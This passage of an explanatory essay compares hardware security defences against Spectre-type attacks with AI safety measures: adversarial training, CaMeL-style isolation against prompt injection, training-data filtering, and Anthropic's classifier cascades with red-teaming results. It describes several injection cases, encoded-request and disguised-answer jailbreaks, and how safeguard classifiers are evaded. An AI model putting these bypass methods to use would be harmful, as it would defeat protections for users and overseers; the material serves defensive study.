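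In each training step, the computer takes a batch of photographs, say of dogs and cats. It cannot try every permitted alteration, so it approximates the worst one. For each colour value, it works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would make the model more wrong, and moves the value slightly in that direction. It repeats this several times, pulling back any value that has moved beyond the limit. Then it adjusts the weights so that the model is better at giving the altered photographs their true labels. It alters the next batch to fool the model with its new weights. Madry and colleagues used seven rounds of alteration for each photograph, so training took roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

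A poor approximation can teach a network to resist the attack used in training without making it robust to stronger ones. The same researchers trained one network on an attack that takes little computation because it alters each image in a single round. The network then classified about 95% of images correctly under that attack and none under the attack with several rounds.

### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

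Adversarial training also made models less accurate on unaltered inputs. Madry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A normally trained model was 95.2% accurate on unaltered photographs but only 3.5% accurate under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%, so the model still misclassified most attacked images. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.3%, which more than doubled the error rate on them.

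Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some tasks force such a choice. In their example, one strong clue gives the right answer a fraction *r* of the time, and the attacker cannot change it enough to matter. There are also many weak clues. Each is only slightly informative, but a model that averages them is almost always right. The attacker can shift each weak clue just enough to make it point the other way. If a model's ordinary error rate is *e*, its accuracy under attack can be at most

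*e* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a model with an ordinary error of 1% can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, because it can reach such a low error only by using the weak clues. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

It is less clear whether real photographs resemble this example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker could usually change a value by only 0.031, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images could exist. The researchers blamed the loss of accuracy on the training methods.

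Later results partly support them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a much larger network and many synthetic images. Their best model was about 94% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but only 74% accurate under attack. The loss of ordinary accuracy was much smaller than in 2018. The researchers predicted from the trend that robustness would level off near 90%, however much computing developers used. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels.

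These figures apply only to alterations in *S*. A sticker on a stop sign changes a small area by a large amount, so it falls outside a set that allows only small changes to each colour value. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail to recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it.

### Teaching a language model to refuse

Chatbot developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples. For safety, these include forbidden requests paired with suitable refusals. This is much like adversarial training. The input *x* is a forbidden request, *y* is the refusal, and *S* contains every way to disguise the request without changing what it asks for. If the request is for a finished school essay, *S* includes the pupil's claim that the essay is a sample for the teacher.

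*S* is hard to define for text. For photographs, a developer can define the set in one line and a computer can search it reasonably well, but nobody can list all the ways to ask for something in words or write a rule that identifies them. Developers instead train the model on a sample of disguised requests, written by human testers or generated by other models. The model then learns, to some extent, to refuse disguises it has not seen, but if the training is too aggressive, it also starts to refuse harmless requests.

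*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety fine-tuning to retrofitting security onto the internet, whose designers did not build it in. The paper argues that gaps remain because a model can act on far more inputs than fine-tuning can cover. Some models refused a request in plain English but answered it when someone translated or encoded it. For 22 months, until July 2024, one simple phrase could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI then tried to teach its models which instructions take priority, but jailbreaks continued to exploit the models' confusion about this.

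Williams-King and colleagues are especially concerned that defence takes more effort than attack. Bloggers with few resources could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while each defence took substantial work and did little against other kinds of attack. Such a defender falls behind even if every repair works. Their examples come from models that are now old, and do not show how much effort a jailbreak takes today. But the underlying problem remained in 2025, when researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence overcame most of the published defences they tested.

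### A specified effect and a statistical one

Processor hardening and adversarial training both protect best against attacks that people have already thought of. Microsoft's compiler recognised code that resembled the first Spectre attacks, and Madry's network withstood the single-round attack it was trained on, but both failed against slightly different attacks.

Speculation barriers and adversarial training differ in what the defender can count on against a familiar attack. A barrier is specified to stop the processor from executing the next read until the check is complete, and on a chip that implements it correctly, it does so however often the attacker tries. When processor defences of this kind failed, researchers could usually identify the false assumption, and engineers could work on it. Retpolines, for example, relied on the assumption that attackers could not steer the prediction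 of returns. Adversarial training makes refusal more likely, but it gives a developer nothing as definite to check. When a request in a new disguise gets past the model, there may be no single assumption to correct.

If training cuts the chance that a disguised request succeeds from 50% to 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. But the attacker now needs an average of 100 attempts per success, up from two.

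AI developers also have less scope for selective hardening, which kept the slowdown from processor defences tolerable. A programmer can harden the routine that handles encryption keys and leave the rest of the program at full speed. An AI developer can concentrate refusal training on a few dangerous subjects, but the same weights produce the model's answers on every other subject, so the training may change those answers too.

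## Isolation: keeping secrets and powers out of reach

Designers who use isolation expect some attacks to succeed, so they leave the attacker little to take, much as shopkeepers empty the till at night and leave the drawer open. Isolation lowers *V*, the value of success to the attacker, whereas hardening mainly lowers *p*, the chance of success.

### Taking the operating system off the map

Each program has its own map of memory, the page table, which the processor uses to translate the program's addresses into places on the memory chips. Before 2018, operating systems also put their own memory on every program's map and marked it off limits. This saved time because programs constantly ask the operating system to open files or send data, and the processor could switch to the operating system and back without changing maps. But the mark was the only thing stopping a program from reading the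 operating system's memory, and Meltdown got past it.

Page-table isolation gives each program a second map of memory. While the program runs, the processor uses a map that omits nearly all of the operating system's memory, so a Meltdown attack can read almost none of it. When the program calls the operating system, the processor switches to the full map, then switches back afterwards. Each switch takes time, so a program that mostly calculates loses little speed, while one that keeps reading small files or sending short messages loses more.

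The flaw stays in the chip and only the secret moves. Newer chips, which block the leak themselves, do not need this defence.

### One website per process

Page-table isolation does not protect secrets in a program's own memory, and a browser holds many of them. Chrome already split its work among several processes (running programs with separate memory), but pages from different websites could share a process. A malicious page could even load a bank's page in a frame inside itself. The browser's rules stopped one page from reading the other, but Spectre bypassed them because the hardware lets a process read all of its own memory.

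Chrome's engineers had concluded, partly from their proof about clocks, that they could not reliably prevent such reads. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how they instead moved "data worth stealing" out of the attacker's process. Each process now handles pages from a single site. If a news article contains an advertisement from another company's site, the two run in different processes, although the reader sees one page.

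Separate processes were not enough, because a page can request files from other sites. A malicious page could request the user's bank statement as if it were a picture. The page could not display the statement, but the data would still arrive in the page's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. A more privileged part of the browser now inspects incoming files and withholds other sites' data when it recognises a format that often carries private information. The whole project took almost 450,000 lines of code.

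Reis and colleagues measured how isolation affected memory use and speed among Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018. The median number of processes displaying pages rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each one held less, so the browser's total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%. Pages began to appear at most 2.25% later. Going back to a previous page slowed more, because that page is often already stored, which leaves no network wait during which the browser can start a new process. Among the faster cases, going back took 227 milliseconds instead of 177.

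Google offset some of this overhead. With Site Isolation on, Chrome could drop its compiler defences against Spectre, which had slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and give web pages back their precise clocks. Site Isolation also helped protect against ordinary programming errors. Reports of bugs that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before launch to two in the six months after, and Site Isolation limited the harm from those two.

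Some data remain exposed. Pages can embed images, videos and scripts from other sites, so these files still enter the embedding site's process. Pages under one registered name, such as a company's mail and its public home page, also count as a single site and can share a process. Because phones have less memory, Google isolated only sites where users enter passwords when it brought the defence to Android in 2019, a year after the desktop launch, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

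### Predictions that cross the boundary

Site Isolation depends on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. Together they separate the processes' memory well, but programs that run on the same core share its branch predictor, which makes Spectre variant 2 possible.

*Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, describes two defences that modern processors have against this. The processor can label each prediction with the privilege level of the code that produced it, so that it doesn't use predictions from ordinary programs while running the operating system's kernel. Or it can clear its predictions when it switches between programs. Clearing is simple but slows the next program, which starts without useful predictions. Labels avoid this slowdown, and newer Intel and Arm chips use them in place of retpolines.

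Researchers have broken this separation several times. In 2022, the Branch History Injection attack leaked kernel memory from Intel chips that had the separation switched on. The chips kept each privilege level's predicted destinations apart, but selected among these predictions using a record of recent branches that ordinary programs could still influence.

In 2025 *Training Solo*, a paper from the Dutch university group VUSec, showed that even perfect separation would not be enough. The labels stop outside code from training the kernel's predictions, but the kernel's own code trains them too, and an ordinary program can influence what the kernel does. The paper's attacks read kernel memory from recent Intel chips at up to 17 kilobytes a second, nearly 80 times as fast as Retbleed did on an Intel chip three years earlier. VUSec also found two hardware faults that broke the separation itself.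 In response, Intel added a new instruction and updated its microcode, the low-level software inside the chip, and Linux developers rearranged the kernel's indirect jumps.

The same month, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich disclosed Branch Privilege Injection. The predictor receives a branch's result and the current privilege level at slightly different times, so a prediction can be labelled with the wrong privilege level. An attacker could then read memory belonging to other users of the same processor, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Expose New Intel CPU Flaws* (2025). The flaw affected Intel chips from the ninth generation onwards. Intel's microcode update slowed an Alder Lake machine by up to 2.7%, and software alternatives slowed machines by 1.6% to 8.3% depending on the chip, according to the researchers' results in HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat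 As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that the effect on standard benchmarks was within normal variation between runs. These accounts are compatible because 2.7% was the worst result on one generation. Intel knew of no attacks outside the laboratory, Techzine reported.

VMScape, another 2025 attack from ETH Zurich, matters most to cloud companies. Their customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine, the host. Chip makers had protected the host's kernel from predictions left by a customer's machine, but not fully protected the ordinary program on the host that runs the simulation. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack could leak that program's memory and expose cryptographic keys.

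The attack leaked 32 bytes a second, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. At that rate, leaking a gigabyte would take more than a year, but a 32-byte key would take one second if the attacker knew where to look. Linux now clears the predictions after a customer's machine has run and before the host program resumes, which typically slows the system by about 1%.

Each repair had fairly low overhead, and each attack took specialists a lot of work to find. But the attacks weaken the boundary that Site Isolation and cloud computing both rely on. Moving a secret to another process protects it only as well as the processor separates the two processes.

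### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

An AI assistant that handles a company's mail has access to secrets, can send messages, and regularly reads text from strangers. A prompt injection needs all three in one place. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and chooses which tools to use (functions the assistant can call, such as sending an email). A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by name, such as "summary 1", without seeing its contents.

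Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. Someone who tampered with the notes could not add a step to this plan, but they could make the quarantined model return their own address instead of Bob's, and the assistant would send them the document.

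Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, pointed out this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and tracks anything derived from it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks this record against a set of rules, which might, for example, allow email only to trusted recipients. Bob's address came from notes that others could edit, so the interpreter would check whether it was already on an approved list and, if not, ask the user.

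CaMeL thus separates instructions from data in the system around the model, since nobody has yet managed to do this reliably inside the model. It does not have to recognise an attack. Willison contrasts it with detectors that catch 99% of known attacks, which he considers a failing grade because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He also worries that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users who face constant requests for approval may start to approve everything.

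### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance, according to a summary of the original results in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger loss of task performance.

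Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran CaMeL with five models on 57 of the tasks. They also used a second language model to rewrite the attacks each time they failed, because a defence can do well against fixed attacks just by blocking their wording.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Highest attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 26% | 0% |
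| GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 53% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63% | 28% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% | 39% | 0.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70% | 40% | 0.5% |

Without a defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting them made almost no difference against CaMeL, as expected, since CaMeL does not judge wording. But with CaMeL, the models failed at many tasks they could otherwise do. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the full benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences because the model has to write longer programs.

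Much of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program for data it will never see, while an ordinary agent reads each result before choosing the next step. The privileged model needs advance information about, for example, whether a calendar tool returns a list or a sentence. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, and the privileged model cannot plan the tasks because it cannot read the list.

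Stronger models plan better, so they lose less task success under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. It cut task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add a description of what each tool returns. They also ran CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, so their figures include the loss from separating planning from reading but not any loss from the rules.

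Other designs are more useful but less certain to stop attacks. SecureClaw lets the agent work step by step and completed 59 of the 97 tasks, though a few attacks succeeded. ROPE, from a team that includes several of AutoDojo's developers, allows a sensitive action only if its details trace back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 60% of the 57 tasks, more than twice as many as CaMeL, while about 4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports near-perfect security from a design named RANDORI, with no loss of usefulness compared with an undefended agent. If that result holds on harder tasks, most of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its particular design rather than from isolation itself.

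The planning problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a branch for each situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence.

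### What still gets through

The separation controls which steps an agent can take, but untrusted data can still influence what happens within them. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one, which opened the attacker's website. The bounds-check attack on processors likewise steers a program only along branches it already has.

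False information can do as much harm as false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted misleading data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 25.0% without its rules and 23.1% with its normal rules. A strict setting, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack. For example, an agent might pay a bill because a message described it as approved. Even if the amount and the payee come from trustworthy records, the decision to pay depended on the message. According to the same paper, complete rules are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

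The rules therefore provide much of the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* supports this with another set of tests. In one group, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its rules switched off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. The encouraging results of Peters-Gill and Foerster both come from versions without rules, so they probably understate how much usefulness is lost under full protection.

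Isolation can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one agent to coordinate two others, each with its own CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but included them in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an order from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

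Such failures were rare in broader tests of five models, with 949 attack cases for each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. After the researchers gave the agents a separate channel for untrusted data, no attack succeeded. On the industrial tasks, this repair lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point on the two strongest models. VMScape exposed the same kind of gap in processors, where engineers had protected the obvious boundary but missed one next to it.

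Isolation cannot separate instructions from data when a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. That request gives the file's author the authority that CaMeL is supposed to withhold. In two trials in *The LLMbda Calculus*, with the rules off, the planner responded to this request by writing a program that could carry out any instructions in the file. Even with better isolation, a system cannot distinguish a user's own to-do list from one that somebody else has edited unless it also has a record of who wrote each line.

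### When the attacker is the user

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, points out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. In a jailbreak, the request itself is the attack, and the privileged model would treat it as legitimate and plan accordingly.

Isolation also depends on how the secret is stored. Chrome could move a bank's data to another process because the data was a distinct set of bytes that the malicious page did not need. The information a language model learns in training is spread across its weights, and every user's request runs through the same weights. A developer therefore cannot leave dangerous chemistry out of the part of the model that one user can reach.

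Isolation still works for anything kept outside the model. A school's homework assistant has the ability to write essays in its weights, so a clever pupil may get it to write one. But if the assistant has no access to the file of exam answers, no trick will extract them. Powers can be isolated too. Someone after money has little reason to jailbreak a bank's chatbot that can look up opening hours but cannot make payments.

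These limits have to come from the company that runs the system. Some defences against prompt injection use the user's request to decide which tools an agent may use. That makes sense when the user is the victim, but it doesn't stop a user who is attacking the system. Fixed limits also narrow what the product can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who recommend designs that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They consider this a good trade-off, but much of the appeal of agents is that they can take on arbitrary tasks.

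### Leaving knowledge out of the model

The nearest equivalent to isolation for knowledge inside a model is never to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with dual-use biology, knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same collection of text, some with the relevant documents and some without.

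The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checks. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A simpler and stricter version removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main collection.

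The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, in which they rated each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which a model can partly answer from hints in the choices. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering showed its clearest advantage when the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back into the models, as anyone can try to do with an open-weight model they have downloaded. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically give way within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant scientific text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden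 subjects, but did not restore the filtered knowledge. An attacker has to find the filtered material and teach it to the model, rather than recover knowledge that a safeguard added after the main training has only suppressed.

That raises the cost of an attack, though the experiment does not show by how much. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is well within reach of a small company, and a determined attacker could spend much more. The models were also small and only moderately knowledgeable. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it is allowed to learn. The tests also measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a project.

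Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. A model with web search can look up some of what the filter removed. The researchers reply that a person could find easily available information without the model's help. This is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can also explain what it finds and combine it with other sources.

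A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control what the model reads, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such companies make use of this weakness. The company could train the model without the hazardous material, store that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. The knowledge would then be outside the weights, where access rules can protect it much as Chrome protects a bank's data. Vaccine researchers could still get full answers, provided that the company can verify who they are.

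## Screening requests and answers with safeguard classifiers

A developer who leaves a dangerous subject in a model's training data can still use a safeguard classifier to screen requests and answers for forbidden content. The classifier is either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal state, and the developer can change it without retraining the main model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two generations of such a system, including their costs and the results of paid attacks on them.

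### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules name what the model must not help with, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and what it may discuss, such as high-school chemistry. They consider the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting false refusals.

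Language models then turn the rules into training examples. Suppose a school wants a classifier for its homework assistant, with rules that permit advice on structuring an essay but forbid writing one. A model without refusal training writes thousands of permitted and forbidden requests, along with answers to them. Other programs translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise forbidden requests in many forms. The developer adds many ordinary, harmless conversations and trains a language model to tell forbidden examples from permitted ones.

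If the rules change, the developer can repeat the process. Anthropic did this in 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks it rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests, the retrained classifier flagged about 85% fewer biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

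### Watching an answer as it appears

Chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay it or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as it is produced. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

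In the school's case, the estimate would stay low while the assistant explained how to order an argument. It would rise as the advice turned into finished paragraphs, and the system would stop the answer after only the beginning of an essay. The system cannot take back what the pupil has already read, so the classifier has to react early. But if it reacts to a single suspicious phrase, it will cut off legitimate answers.

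Sharma and colleagues used 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks to check whether their classifier reacted early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of the answers. In 1.17% of the attempts, it stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

### What the first system cost and what it withstood

The version designed for everyday use screened for help with chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on kinds of jailbreaks they had left out of its training. These jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its refusal training, and less than 5% of the time after the researchers added the classifiers.

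The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of this came from reading requests, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in a sample of real traffic, compared with about 600 for answers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier paid people to attack a different version, a practice called red-teaming. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

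That prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to deploy. The evidence for the deployable system came mainly from automated tests. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bounty programme on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

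One report to the original programme had also appeared to show a completely successful attack. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with many steps of a complex project. Their example is a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If an unprotected model gives such a person a 95% chance of success at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The most successful red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions. If an attacker likewise gets full detail on 60% of the steps, but only half the detail and a 50% chance of success on the rest, the average chance per step is 77%. The chance of finishing is then 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million.

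The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. Sharma and colleagues point out that real novices could recover from some mistakes by asking further questions, so the true reduction would be smaller. But the example shows that a safeguard that often fails on single questions can still make a long project much harder.

### Reading the request and the answer together

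Later attacks showed that attackers could evade two separate classifiers by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the pair, because a larger model had to read the answers.

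Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak of this general type and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive worse help, which lowers *V*, the value of success. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured, because the large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

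### A cheap check on everything

To reduce the compute needed, the researchers arranged classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and reads every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to refer a request instead of refusing it. A company receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A large classifier costs one cent per request, misses 5 attacks and flags 500 harmless requests. A small detector costs a thousandth as much. On a sensitive setting, it misses 1 attack but flags 55,000 requests. On a less sensitive setting, it flags 500 harmless requests, the same number as the large classifier, but misses 20 attacks.

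| Invented design | Cost of screening | Harmless requests refused | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier reads everything | $10,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Sensitive detector refuses what it flags | $10 | 54,901 | 1 |
| Strict detector refuses what it flags | $10 | 500 | 20 |
| Sensitive detector refers what it flags to the large classifier | $560 | At most 500 | At most 6 |

If the sensitive detector refused requests itself, more than 5% of harmless requests would fail. In the cascade, each of its false alarms costs the company one cent, and the user usually still gets an answer. The company can therefore use a sensitive setting. It also needs one, because attacks that the detector misses never reach the large classifier.

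The average cost per request is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one and *f* is the fraction of requests that get both. In the researchers' first cascade, the cheap check was a language model that cost about a third as much as the expensive one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The supposedly cheap check accounted for 77% of this because it read everything.

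### Reading the model's internal state

The final system replaced that small language model with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low.

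The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already interpreted the text. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-weight model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to watch answers as they appear is difficult because two training examples may begin with the same harmless sentence before one turns harmful. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared sentence as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave each token a training weight that grows exponentially with its score, so a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4 (*e*⁸ ≈ 2,981). This barely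 penalizes the probe for giving the opening sentence a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe was nearly as good at stopping attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself. The probe and the language model also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines their scores on the exchanges that the probe passes on to the language model, weighting the probe's score at 55% and the language model's at 45%.

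The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Running it takes almost no compute, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters does not apply to probes, because a probe reads the model's internal state. If a model has to decode a hidden request before answering, the decoded request may leave traces in the activations that a probe could detect, but this is not guaranteed.

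### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each design. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions, and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the round. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The study classed a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

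| Design | Computing, relative to the older system | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
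| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is the final system's computing as a share of the older classifier system's, not of Claude's. If the older system added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's estimate that the new system would add roughly 1% if it screened Claude Opus 4 traffic. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut even the large classifier's computing to a third.

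The final system scored a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service, and would have refused one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. In the table's like-for-like comparison, the drop is about a third, from 0.073% for the older design to 0.050% for the new one. The cascade without a probe refused fewer requests than either design.

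The vulnerability rate fell by almost three-quarters, from one per 53,000 queries to one per 198,000, but these figures are based on very few discoveries. If the oldest and newest designs were equally vulnerable, and each query had the same small chance of exposing a flaw, the newest would still have had no more than one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a total that low less than 5% of the time. The researchers also changed half the questions and some of the rewards between rounds, so the comparison is not exact.

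The times red-teamers reported also suggest that the later designs were harder to break, though less clearly. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions under the oldest design, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one did so under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. None did so under either cascade. The five high-risk vulnerabilities in the earlier cascade took an average of 33 hours each to find, and the only one in the final system took 30 hours.

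Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The finder's hours alone understate the effort an attack takes, because they leave out the time of everyone who failed. Someone who chose the right approach at the start would need far less time, but nobody knows in advance which approach that is.

A system can have a universal jailbreak even if a bounty programme finds none. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to the cascade of two language models without finding one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

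### Google's and OpenAI's cascades

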